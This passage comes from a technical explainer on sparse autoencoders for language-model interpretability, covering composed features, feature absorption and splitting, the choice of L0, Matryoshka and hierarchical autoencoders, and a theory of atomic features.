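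This looks strange but follows from the L1 penalty. Put "red" at (1, 0), "blue" at (−1, 0), "square" at (0, 1) and "circle" at (0, −1), and take a red square whose redness p is larger than its squareness q. The composed dictionary can rebuild it exactly from two entries:

(p, q) = ((p + q)/√2)·red square + ((p − q)/√2)·red circle

The composed coefficients add up to √2·p, while the factored ones add up to p + q. The composed sum is smaller whenever the weaker part is at least 41% as strong as the stronger one. Averaged over all strengths between 0 and 1, the totals are about 0.94 for the composed dictionary and 1 for the factored one. Both descriptions use two entries, so they have the same L0, and the composed dictionary only has a slightly smaller average sum. It also describes a red object that is only faintly square as a red square plus some red circle, which is a poor explanation.

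One reader of the post argued that the autoencoders had succeeded, because their training data contained no information about which axes the experimenters had called features. This is right when the strengths are equal, but too strong when they are independent, because redness and squareness then vary independently and the diagonal coordinates don't. When one diagonal coordinate is at its maximum, the other must be zero. A method that looked for independent variables could therefore find the original axes. Chanind's suggestion that a good dictionary contains the things that can vary freely would also select them, but the L1 penalty doesn't reward independence.

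### Trying to fix it

Anders and colleagues also tried two forms of Till's overlap penalty. One was the average cosine similarity between latents, counting opposite directions as negative. It had no effect because it depends only on the angles between latents, and the four diagonal directions are the four original ones rotated by 45 degrees, which leaves those angles unchanged.

The other form averaged the absolute values. Some autoencoders again learned the diagonals, while in others two latents collapsed onto the same direction, leaving another direction with no latent. Each collapsed latent has an overlap of 1 with the other and 0 with the remaining two, a total of 1. To reach the empty direction, it would have to pass halfway between the axes, where its overlap with each of the other three is 0.71, a total of 2.12. The penalty for this higher overlap keeps it in place. This remedy might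 work better in spaces with more dimensions, where latents have more ways around each other.

They then changed the data so that 75% of the inputs contained only one part, such as "red" without any shape. More autoencoders found the separate features, but no learning rate or penalty made them do so consistently. In the post's summary, they cite this as evidence that the failure persists even when an autoencoder usually sees the features on their own.

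The L1 penalty probably didn't cause that result, though. To reconstruct "red" alone with strength p, the composed dictionary needs equal amounts of "red square" and "red circle", with coefficients that add up to √2·p. The factored dictionary needs only a single coefficient of p. With independent strengths and 75% single-part inputs, the coefficients for exact reconstruction add up to about 0.77 on average for the composed dictionary and 0.63 for the factored one. The factored dictionary has the lower average once single-part inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. So at 75% the training objective favours the factored dictionary, and the autoencoders that didn't learn it seem to have got stuck in worse solutions.

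Till suspected something similar from the results with equal strengths. The best solution there has latents pointing exactly along the diagonals, and few settings came close to it. He suggested that training might get stuck in poor solutions in such a small space. Evan Anders, the post's lead author, replied that larger dictionaries were less prone to this in preliminary experiments.

The experiment's greatest limit is that two sets of two options is a special case. The composed and factored dictionaries both have four entries, so representing combinations takes no extra width. With ten options in each set, each part would appear in a tenth of the inputs and each pair in a hundredth. Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the parts when the sets are large, with a possible exception for two features that rarely occur without each other. A reader mentioned an earlier experiment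 with many more features and dimensions, in which some settings had reconstructed the original data perfectly. Anders later concluded that two sets of this kind weren't the best way to study the problem. The experiment shows that L1 training can produce combinations rather than parts even when the parts vary independently, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a language model.

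### Drawing animals from fifty variables

A LessWrong thought experiment that predates Bushnaq's thousand animals illustrates the same worry more vividly. A network is given the prompt "draw me a giraffe" and draws one. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers that describe the animal, such as its furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw the animal from those numbers alone.

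The person who proposed the example expected that a sparse autoencoder trained on the second half, with requests for many different animals, would find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". A wider autoencoder might add "fat giraffe". The drawing layers don't use any animal concepts, but someone looking at this dictionary could conclude that the network had packed a great many of them into a small space. Unlike a table of known animals, these layers would draw a unicorn if someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, even if none had appeared in training.

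The example reflects a general claim that useful variables are usually not sparse. Temperature and volume are good variables for describing a gas because both always have a value and any temperature can occur with any volume. Sparse variables are partly redundant, since the presence of an elephant makes a giraffe unlikely, and a network can save space by replacing them with a few variables that combine freely. On this view, sparse autoencoders undo the compression that made the network's variables useful. Bushnaq's later example is less one-sided because some of its circuits read whole animals.

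Another commenter replied that a language model, unlike a network with one job, has a huge number of tasks and does roughly one of them on any given input. A full set of variables for every task would be far too large for its activations, and mostly useless, because the height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb rarely matter together. The network can reuse the same space for different tasks. Each task's variables may all be active together, but they are sparse across the training data because the task is rare.

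A dictionary of limited width can cover more tasks if its entries are shared attributes rather than whole concepts. If every task needed a thousand entries for specific concepts, a dictionary with 32,768 latents could cover about 32 tasks. With fifty attributes per task, it could cover about 655. The sparsity penalty still favours a single "elephant" latent on an elephant input, but using attributes saves 950 entries per task, and these may reduce the error on other inputs by enough to outweigh the penalty.

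How these pressures balance depends on how common animals are. Using the figures from above, switching from "elephant" to its attributes raises the sum of the coefficients from 1 to about 7.1. If animals appear on a fraction p of inputs, the average sparsity penalty rises by about 6.1λp, and the freed entries have to reduce the loss elsewhere by more than that. This is easy if animals are rare, but may not be if they are common. The autoencoder could also compromise by giving the most common animals their own latents and describing the others by attributes. Such a mixture is consistent with the reply, but it would be awkward for circuit analysis, since "size" would have its own latent for an okapi but not for a dog.

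Another argument for parts in the same discussion concerns clusters. If the activations form clusters around y, z and y + z, and there is room for only two latents, then latents for y and z cover all three clusters. Any other choice of two cluster centres requires a negative coefficient, which autoencoders don't allow. This argument also depends on width, because an autoencoder with a third latent can use it for y + z and lower its L0.

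One participant and some colleagues had also tested whether autoencoders merely find patterns in the text. They trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M with randomised weights, so the network had learned nothing. Most of the latents had no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single word. The latents from the trained network looked much better, so what a network has learned evidently affects the latents. This doesn't answer the objection about drawing animals, because the fifty numbers in that example are learned too, and the autoencoder is still expected to find giraffes in them.

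### What happens when L0 is too low

With fifty attributes active on one input, the choice of L0 matters a great deal. An autoencoder that may use only 20 latents can't represent all fifty values separately, whatever its width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied how a dictionary changes when its L0 is lower than the number of features that are actually active. (David Chanin is the chanind who objected to Bushnaq's example.)

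They began with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first tended to be active along with each of the others. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then set L0 to 1.8, using a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, and started training from the correct dictionary. During training, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction. If the first feature instead tended to be absent when the others were active, they picked up a negative amount of it.

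The negative case could be especially confusing in language, where most topics rarely appear with most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" just because the two don't usually appear together.

A small calculation from their proof shows why the mixing lowers the error. It uses two perpendicular features of strength 1 and allows only one latent to be active. Feature 1 appears alone on 40% of inputs, both features appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. If the latent points along feature 1, it reconstructs that feature perfectly but misses all of feature 2, so the average squared error is 0.4. If it instead points along 0.6 of feature 1 plus 0.4 of feature 2, the error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, which lowers the average to 0.154.

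A composed dictionary, with one latent for feature 1 and another for both features together, would do better still, because it would have zero error and never more than one latent active at a time. The mixed latents in this work and the "red square" latents in the toy experiment are therefore closely related. When an autoencoder can't use enough latents to represent the parts separately, it puts more than one part into a latent. If it has spare width, it can give a frequent combination its own latent. Otherwise, it has to tilt its existing latents.

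Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result for autoencoders that read and write along the same directions and have no offsets. If some inputs have more active features than the limit allows, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Suppose the limit leaves out "square" on some red squares. Tilting "red" towards "square" by a small amount ε reduces the error on those inputs in proportion to ε. It increases the error on other inputs only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The proof implies that even uncorrelated features mix if they sometimes occur together. They didn't mix in the experiments, presumably because a trained autoencoder can use its offsets to supply the average amount of whatever it leaves out.

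They also tried fifty features, of which eleven were active on average. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder found all fifty. With an L0 of 18, some latents were wrong but many were right, while with an L0 of 5, every latent was affected. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built from the correct features. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by plotting their error against L0, and on such a plot the correct dictionary would look worse than the wrong one.

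Starting with a low L0 was also hard to correct later. When L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, but when it fell from 20 to 11, the autoencoder learned the correct features.

Even a well-chosen L0 may not be enough to recover the true features of more difficult data. Korznikov and colleagues report that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in their own synthetic test.

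### Looking for the right L0 in Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows how many features are active in a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the dictionary itself. If many latents contain some of the same extra feature, their directions become more similar. Two latents that each contain 0.3 of it and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 instead of 0. Their metric is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents. In the example with fifty features, it was lowest at the correct L0 of 11.

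They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B. At layer 5, the metric rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. At layer 12, it was lowest at an L0 of around 200 for the batch version of TopK, and around 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent. They estimated that the right L0 for that layer was roughly 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders they surveyed, across various models, had an L0 below 100.

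Sparse probing, which tests how well a small number of latents can predict a labelled property of the text, provided a check on the metric. Over more than a hundred tasks, performance peaked near the L0 where the metric was about to rise. This supports the metric because the tasks don't depend on it. But successful probing doesn't show that the model's circuits use these latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think the metric is better at showing that L0 is too low than at finding the exact optimum, because at layer 5 it was nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values. There may also be no single optimum for the whole dictionary. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed.

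When applied to the elephant problem, the metric also depends on the disputed assumption that the network's features are nearly perpendicular, because it treats overlap between latents as a sign of mixing. Bushnaq's fifty attributes are perpendicular, so they score 0. If his thousand animals point in random directions in the same space, they score about 0.11 on average, and real animals with shared attributes could score higher. The metric would therefore favour the attributes even if every circuit in the network used whole animals as inputs. Till's overlap penalty has the same bias.

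The correct L0 also depends on what the units are. For a red square, it is 1 if the network's features are colour-shape pairs and 2 if they are separate colours and shapes. For an elephant, it is 1 if the feature is the whole concept and 50 if the features are its attributes. The researchers in the synthetic experiments could count the features because they had chosen them. Similarly, Makelov and colleagues could set L0 to three for their name-copying task because earlier work had identified three attributes. Raising L0 removes one obstacle to finding attributes, but it doesn't force an autoencoder to use them. With equal strengths and an L0 of 2, the composed and factored dictionaries both rebuild every coloured shape perfectly.

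No setting of L0 or λ can supply information that the autoencoder never receives. Two networks could have identical first thirty layers, so that both produce the same fifty numbers for any given animal. One network then draws the animal from attributes such as furriness and size, while the other uses the direction for each whole animal to look up where it lives. A sparse autoencoder trained on layer thirty gets the same activations from both networks and minimises the same loss, so it will favour the same dictionary even though one network uses attributes and the other uses whole animals.

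## What do sparse autoencoders trained on language models find?

Sparse autoencoders trained on language models find broad latents, narrow latents and mixtures of the two. The same dictionary may have one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short". What each latent covers depends partly on the dictionary's width and L0, which the experimenter chooses, so it doesn't reflect the model alone.

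### Feature splitting

A broad latent in a small dictionary often gives way to several narrower latents in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a wider dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, where one latent is active on tokens starting with a capital "L" and another on tokens starting with a lowercase "l".

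To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes to predict a word's first letter from the single best latent, then from the best two, and so on. Adding another latent made the probe clearly more accurate for the letter L but made little difference for N. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both L latents are easy to find and a person can add them up, just as they could add "red square" and "red circle" to get "red".

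Wider dictionaries also contain information that smaller ones lack. To distinguish this new information from splitting, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved latents between dictionaries of different widths for the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a latent from the wider dictionary to the smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries new information. If it raises the error, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the sum now includes it twice, as happens with "bunny", "cute" and "furry".

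Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were new compared with a dictionary half as wide. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure".

The other latents mostly represented what the smaller dictionary already could, but with fewer latents active at once. Some closely resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". It is hard to tell from a narrow latent alone whether it is a fragment or a combination, because "blue square" is both a fragment of "blue" and a combination of "blue" and "square".

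### A latent that misses "short"

Feature absorption is harder to notice. A general latent remains in the wider dictionary, but it no longer activates on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent represents the general feature there.

Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using a spelling task, where the right answers are known. In their prompts, they gave examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at that word, then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe.

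In a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most of them but not on "short", although a probe for words that start with S classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its coefficient on "short" was about five times as large as latent 6510's on other S words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

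They then removed latents one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the wrong letters. Removing latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they took the probe's direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of it had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the small "starts with S" part of the latent to spell the word.

This is better evidence than a successful probe alone because it shows that the model's behaviour depends on an attribute that this dictionary stores inside a latent for a whole word. Someone who had read only a description of latent 1085 would have no reason to expect it to affect spelling.

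### Absorption in vectors

Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption can lower an autoencoder's loss. Let s be the unit vector for "starts with S" and t a perpendicular unit vector for everything else the model represents about "short". Suppose that the activation is s for other S words and s + t for "short". The natural dictionary has one latent for s and one for t. Absorption changes both latents by an amount δ, between 0 and 1:

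| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with S | s − δt | s |
| Short | t | t + δs |

On other S words, the general latent has a coefficient of 1 and the "short" latent has 0, so the reconstruction is s, as it should be. On "short", the general latent's coefficient falls to 1 − δ and the "short" latent's is 1:

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t

The reconstruction is exact for every δ, but the coefficients on "short" add up to 2 − δ instead of 2. At δ = 1 the general latent is off and the "short" latent's direction is s + t, the full activation for the word, so the attribute is now entirely in the concept latent.

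In this version of the proof, the "short" latent's direction can become longer than 1. If the direction must keep unit length, as autoencoders usually require, the latent's coefficient must be √(1 + δ²), and the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). This still falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to about 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards absorption therefore lowers the L1 penalty, while L0 stays at 2 until absorption is complete and then drops to 1.

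The SAE doesn't change the activation for "short", so a circuit that projects it onto s still gets 1, even when the "starts with S" latent has a coefficient of 0. Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes has the same kind of mismatch, but there no dictionary can match all the read-offs. For "short", a dictionary could match both, because s and t are perpendicular and add up to the activation, but training for sparsity favours a different one. Better training could therefore eliminate absorption without solving Bushnaq's problem.

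In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on sums of four perpendicular features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the latent for the first absorbed the second. The other two latents stayed correct.

Absorption can also be partial. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent stayed on when both were present, but its coefficient was about 0.67 instead of 1. Elephants are closer to this case than the word "short" is, because "short" always starts with S, but text occasionally mentions a pink elephant. A "grey" latent might therefore still activate on ordinary elephants, but too weakly.

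Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent dominates. The measure also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word has little effect.

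### Taking a concept latent apart

If a concept latent's direction contains the directions of its attributes, it may be possible to recover them. Leask and colleagues tried to do this with a meta-autoencoder, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first instead of on the model's activations. It represents each direction d as a weighted sum of a few new directions:

d ≈ c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + c₃m₃ + …

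The original dictionary had 49,152 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which gave the meta-autoencoder 49,152 vectors to train on. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per vector. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, described each one based on the original latents that contained it. Here are some of the parts it found:

| Original latent | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, German, outer space, electricity, an initial capital E |
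| Rugby | sport, sports leagues, Ireland, an initial R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Several of these are attributes in the sense used for elephants, since Einstein was a scientist, famous and German. Others are looser associations. Android isn't a Californian city, but its developer, Google, is based in one, and the capital E is a property of Einstein's name.

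Leask and colleagues tested the descriptions of a latent's parts by asking GPT-4o-mini to use them to pick the original latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 randomly sampled latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, though, so knowing that "rugby" is related to sport would often be enough.

The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary sparse autoencoder of similar width trained on GPT-2's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with that of the most similar ordinary latent and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. Many narrow latents in a wide dictionary are therefore roughly sums of broader latents from a small dictionary.

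The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The rest could be attributes that didn't fit into four parts per latent. It could also be something specific to each concept, such as the label that chanind thinks an elephant needs. If an animal's label and attributes contribute equally to its vector, as in the hundred-dimensional example, the attributes alone would explain about half of its squared length.

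Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in wide dictionaries can often be divided further and that narrower dictionaries miss information, so no single width gives a complete list of basic units. They recommend trying several widths and choosing one that suits the task. They are unsure whether basic units exist.

The experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 uses "German" and "scientist" when it processes "Einstein". Like an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the meta-autoencoder receives no information about the later layers. A circuit that looks up facts about Einstein could read the whole direction even if that direction is exactly a sum of attributes.

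The meta-autoencoder is also trained for sparsity, so it could learn a single "German scientist" part even if the network has separate features for "German" and "scientist". A more direct test would change only the "German" part of Einstein's activation and check whether the model's answers about his nationality change while its answers about his profession stay the same, as in the test that made the model place Paris in Asia.

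### Matryoshka autoencoders

Another response is to change the training so that the general latents survive. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, nested inside each other like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. The first 6,144 have to do the same, then the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and finally all 65,536. The main part of the loss is the sum of their errors:

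‖a − â₁‖² + ‖a − â₂‖² + … + ‖a − â₅‖²

Here â₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary and â₅ the one from the full dictionary.

The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in a small dictionary and the "short" latent is only in the full one. Without absorption, the small dictionary reconstructs s but misses t, for a squared error of 1. With full absorption, its S latent is off, so it reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. If both dictionaries have an L1 penalty, absorption reduces the total penalty by about 1.59λ, with λ from the small dictionary and 0.59λ from the full one. With λ = 0.1, that reduction is about 0.16, compared with an added error of 1.

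Nested dictionaries discourage absorption only when a boundary falls between the two latents. If both are among the first 2,048, every dictionary contains both, and absorption doesn't worsen reconstruction in any of them. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the boundaries at random during training, so that they eventually separate most pairs, but fixed boundaries did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B.

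They compared the method with several standard designs at layer 12 of that model. These are the results for an average L0 of 40, alongside the batch version of TopK:

| Measure | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The slightly worse reconstruction is expected, since absorption allowed more reconstruction with the same number of active latents. At higher L0 values, the two kinds of reconstruction preserved the model's ability to predict text about equally well. Training the five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer.

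In a dictionary with 300 latents for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", but its general latent stayed active on both names.

Bussmann and colleagues also report less composition, meaning fewer latents like "red triangle". They infer this from each latent's lower cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour. This evidence is less convincing than the absorption result because, like Till's overlap penalty, the measure penalises features whose directions really are similar.

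The nested loss also doesn't guarantee that the small dictionaries will find the right general directions. *HiPACE* (2026) analyses data with a general direction v, present in every example, and a perpendicular remainder for each specific kind. Showing that a one-latent dictionary inside the full one learns v requires a further assumption about the data or the training, because the average activation contains some of every remainder as well as v. If the K kinds are equally common and their remainders are as long as v, the average remainder is 1/√K times as long as v. The average activation therefore tilts away from v only slightly for a hundred kinds (0.1), but much more for two (0.71). *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant, composed or hard to interpret.

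### Separate dictionaries for parents and children

Matryoshka training leaves the latents in one long list, and a person has to work out which specific latents belong to which general ones. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build these relationships into the autoencoder. They start from earlier work by Park and colleagues, which found that language models represent a specific concept as a general concept plus a remainder:

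corgi = dog + (corgi, given dog)

The architecture has an ordinary TopK autoencoder for general concepts such as "dog". Each latent in this autoencoder has its own small autoencoder, with 16 or 64 sublatents that share a subspace of a few dimensions. The small autoencoder runs only when its parent latent is active, and it can use only one sublatent at a time. A corgi can therefore activate "dog" and "corgi, given dog", but not the second without the first, so the "corgi" sublatent can't completely absorb "dog".

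To stop the parents from serving only as switches for their children, Muchane and colleagues include the error of the parents' reconstruction in the loss, with a small weight:

‖a − â‖² + 0.1‖a − â(parents only)‖²

They also add a penalty on overlap between one parent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction, plus a small L1 penalty.

This design was trained on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed the activations considerably better than standard TopK autoencoders with the same number of top-level latents. Part of this gain is unsurprising, because each of the 32 active parents can add a sublatent, so up to 64 directions contribute to each reconstruction. Absorption was also lower and grew more slowly as the dictionaries became wider.

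Another test compared the eight most active latents at the end of a sentence with those at the end of its translation. Two sets with no latents in common differ by 16. For English and French, the average difference was 8.4 with the hierarchical design and 9.8 with the standard one. This is a modest sign that the hierarchical design's general latents depend less on the language.

Many of the learned families make sense. A "marriage" latent has sublatents for divorce and engagement, and an "airport" latent has one for American airports. Other sublatents aren't really kinds of the parent concept, such as the one for Stanford under "Bay Area", which is a place within the area. The groups fit the structure imposed by the design, but this doesn't establish that the model computes "Bay Area" first and then adds Stanford.

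### Attributes that cut across kinds

Representing a concept as its parent plus a remainder works well for nested attributes. Every elephant is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, so "elephant" can be "mammal" plus whatever distinguishes elephants from other mammals. Size and colour don't nest this way. Only some mammals are large or grey, and so are some houses and suits. A single tree can't put "elephant" beneath "mammal", "large" and "grey", because none of these three categories contains another.

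The hierarchical design could in principle handle this by making all three of them top-level latents, since many can be active together. But its limit of 32 counts only parents, which favours nesting one attribute under another. A red square takes up two of the 32 places if "red" and "square" are separate parents, but only one if "square, given red" is a sublatent of "red". For ten colours and ten shapes, nesting gives ten parents and a hundred sublatents, with "square" appearing ten times and no general latent for it. A circuit that reads shape would then have ten edges for squares.

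Matryoshka autoencoders don't impose a tree, and their smallest dictionary might do better with latents for attributes that many kinds of things share. For example, ten colours and ten shapes make 100 kinds of object, so a dictionary of 20 latents can describe them all only by using a separate latent for each colour and each shape. But two latents must then be active for each object, and the advantage is much less clear for Bushnaq's animals.

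Suppose the small dictionary can use only one latent per animal, and each of the fifty attributes is equally likely to be 0.14 or −0.14. A latent for "large" explains 2% of a large animal's squared length. A latent for animals that share five attributes, such as large, grey, hairless, slow and heavy, explains 10%, and 32 such latents cover every combination of those five attributes. Sparsity therefore favours groups of similar animals even in the small dictionary. These groups are more general than "elephant", but they don't give a circuit a "size" latent to use.

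Some evidence points the other way. Matryoshka autoencoders preserved first letters well, and words that share a first letter, such as "short", "snake" and "seven", can have little else in common. Bussmann and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict professions from biased examples in which, for instance, all the nurses were women, and then removed the latents for gender. Accuracy on profession recovered more with Matryoshka latents than with other designs, so they seem better at separating attributes that can vary independently. But every word has one definite first letter, and the gender test removes a set of latents rather than looking for a single correct one. Neither result shows whether these dictionaries can isolate an attribute like size, which varies by degree and contributes a little to many concepts.

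### Does "yellow shovel" contain the latents for "shovel"?

If latents behaved like independent parts, adding an adjective to a noun would leave the noun's latents active and switch on others. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this prediction in toy models and language models.

Their toy activations were sums of known, nearly perpendicular features, each present 20% of the time. After training an autoencoder, they recorded which latents were active for each feature alone and for pairs of features together. If features combine cleanly, the latents for a pair should be the union of the latents for its members. Overlap with this union was usually between 0.8 and 1, where 1 means the sets are identical. In larger toy models, overlap was poor when the dictionary had far fewer latents than features, and it rose sharply as the number of latents increased.

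This result was good even for dictionaries with somewhat fewer latents than features. However, absorption arises when a general feature always accompanies a specific one, and no toy feature did this because the features occurred independently.

For the language models, Bolik and colleagues used 200 nouns and gave each up to five compatible adjectives. They placed each phrase in the sentence "This is a …" and looked only at the latents active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the noun's original latents. The share rose with more adjectives and often in deeper layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

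Part of this loss is unavoidable in TopK autoencoders, where any new latent has to displace an old one. But the main results came from Google's public autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, which don't have this restriction. Those autoencoders use Matryoshka training, which greatly reduces absorption for first letters but doesn't make a noun's latents stable.

Bolik and colleagues take this as evidence that absorption can't be the main cause. If it were, they would expect Matryoshka dictionaries to lose noticeably fewer latents than other designs. They also think interference alone is unlikely to explain such a large loss. Many of the lost latents were close to their activation threshold rather than strongly suppressed. In the middle layers, up to about 60% of them had been active at an earlier layer, which suggests the model had represented the information before it disappeared from the noun's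 latents.

The measure treats all latents equally, so losing one with a tiny coefficient counts as much as losing the one that contributes most to the reconstruction. Losing 40% of the latents could therefore remove much less than 40% of the vector. The model's activation also changes when "yellow" comes before "shovel", because the model uses each word's activation to predict what follows and because the noun's position in the sentence shifts. Some lost latents may therefore reflect real changes in the activation, which an accurate dictionary should show.

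They also checked whether a category shares more latents with members that people consider typical, so that "bird" would share more with "robin" than with "penguin". The overlap was essentially unrelated to people's typicality ratings. But comparisons of the model's full activations didn't match those ratings well either, so the autoencoder alone doesn't explain the failure.

These results mean that a dictionary with good latents for "tiny" and "elephant" may not use both to represent a tiny elephant. Some of the usual latents for "elephant" might stay off, and others that appear for neither word alone might turn on. To find out whether this comes from the model or the dictionary, researchers would have to compare the model's activations directly and check which of the missing directions later circuits still use.

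## Is there one correct set of base units?

Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that activations can have exactly one efficient decomposition, into units they call atoms. Dictionaries trained with different widths, sparsity settings and methods contain different latents, which might suggest that no set of base units is the correct one. The paper's explanation is that each dictionary contains only some of the atoms.

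### The atomic theory

The theory's one postulate is the equation a = Az from the discussion of compressed sensing. Under this postulate, every activation is an exact sum of a few atoms with non-negative coefficients. M is the width of the atomic dictionary A, and K is the largest L0 required for any input. Peng and colleagues compare alternative dictionaries by these two numbers.

The directions also have to satisfy a condition called the lower restricted isometry property. Let B be the matrix of a dictionary that uses at most k entries per input. There must be a fixed number γ above zero such that

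‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of coefficients v with at most 2k non-zero entries. In plain words, no combination of up to 2k directions can cancel out, or nearly cancel out, unless its coefficients are all small. The limit is 2k because two different descriptions of the same activation, each with k entries, differ by a combination of up to 2k entries that sums to zero. If no such combination exists, each activation has only one description of that length.

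Finally, the features have to occur in enough combinations. Peng and colleagues call the values rich if, for every set of K features, some inputs use only those features, in proportions too varied to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. With K = 2, if "red" and "square" always have equal strengths, every red square lies on one line and richness fails. If their strengths vary independently, red squares fill part of a plane, which is enough for that pair.

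Under these conditions, Theorem 1 limits what any other exact dictionary can look like:

| Width of the other dictionary | Entries it needs on some input |
|---|---|
| Less than M | At least 2K |
| Exactly M | More than K |
| More than M | At least K |

Peng and colleagues call an exact dictionary efficient if it stays below these limits. The only efficient one is the atomic dictionary itself.

Part of the proof goes as follows. Any K atoms span a K-dimensional space, and richness means that the inputs spread throughout it. A dictionary that used at most K − 1 entries per input could cover only finitely many lower-dimensional pieces of that space, which can't fill it. If another dictionary has the same width and the same K, each set of K atoms must span the same space as some set of K of its entries. When two sets of atoms share exactly one atom, their spans meet in a single line. The spans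 of the matching sets in the other dictionary must meet in that line too, so one of its entries is the shared atom.

Richness is a strong requirement because it covers every set of K features, including "red" with "blue", which an object of a single colour never has together. The isometry condition also rules out some familiar cases, such as the toy experiment with two colours and two shapes. The network in that experiment put "red" and "blue" in opposite directions, so equal amounts of the two cancel. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and the pairs that autoencoders learned there don't contradict it.

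### Are the thousand animals atoms?

What follows applies Peng and colleagues' theorem to Bushnaq's example, which they don't discuss. Suppose that each input contains one animal. The theory requires non-negative values, so suppose also that no attribute has a value below zero.

The animal dictionary has 1,000 entries and each input uses one, so M is 1,000 and K is 1. The isometry condition therefore concerns only pairs of animals, and it holds as long as no two point in the same or opposite directions. Even if the horse and donkey directions have an inner product of 0.9, γ can be about 0.3. Richness requires only that each animal appear somewhere on its own. The animals meet both conditions, so they qualify as atoms.

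The attribute dictionary is also exact and has only 50 entries. Because it is smaller, the theorem requires it to use at least two entries on some input. It uses all 50 on each input, so the theorem allows it. But it isn't efficient in the paper's sense, because it has 950 fewer entries but uses fifty times as many on each input.

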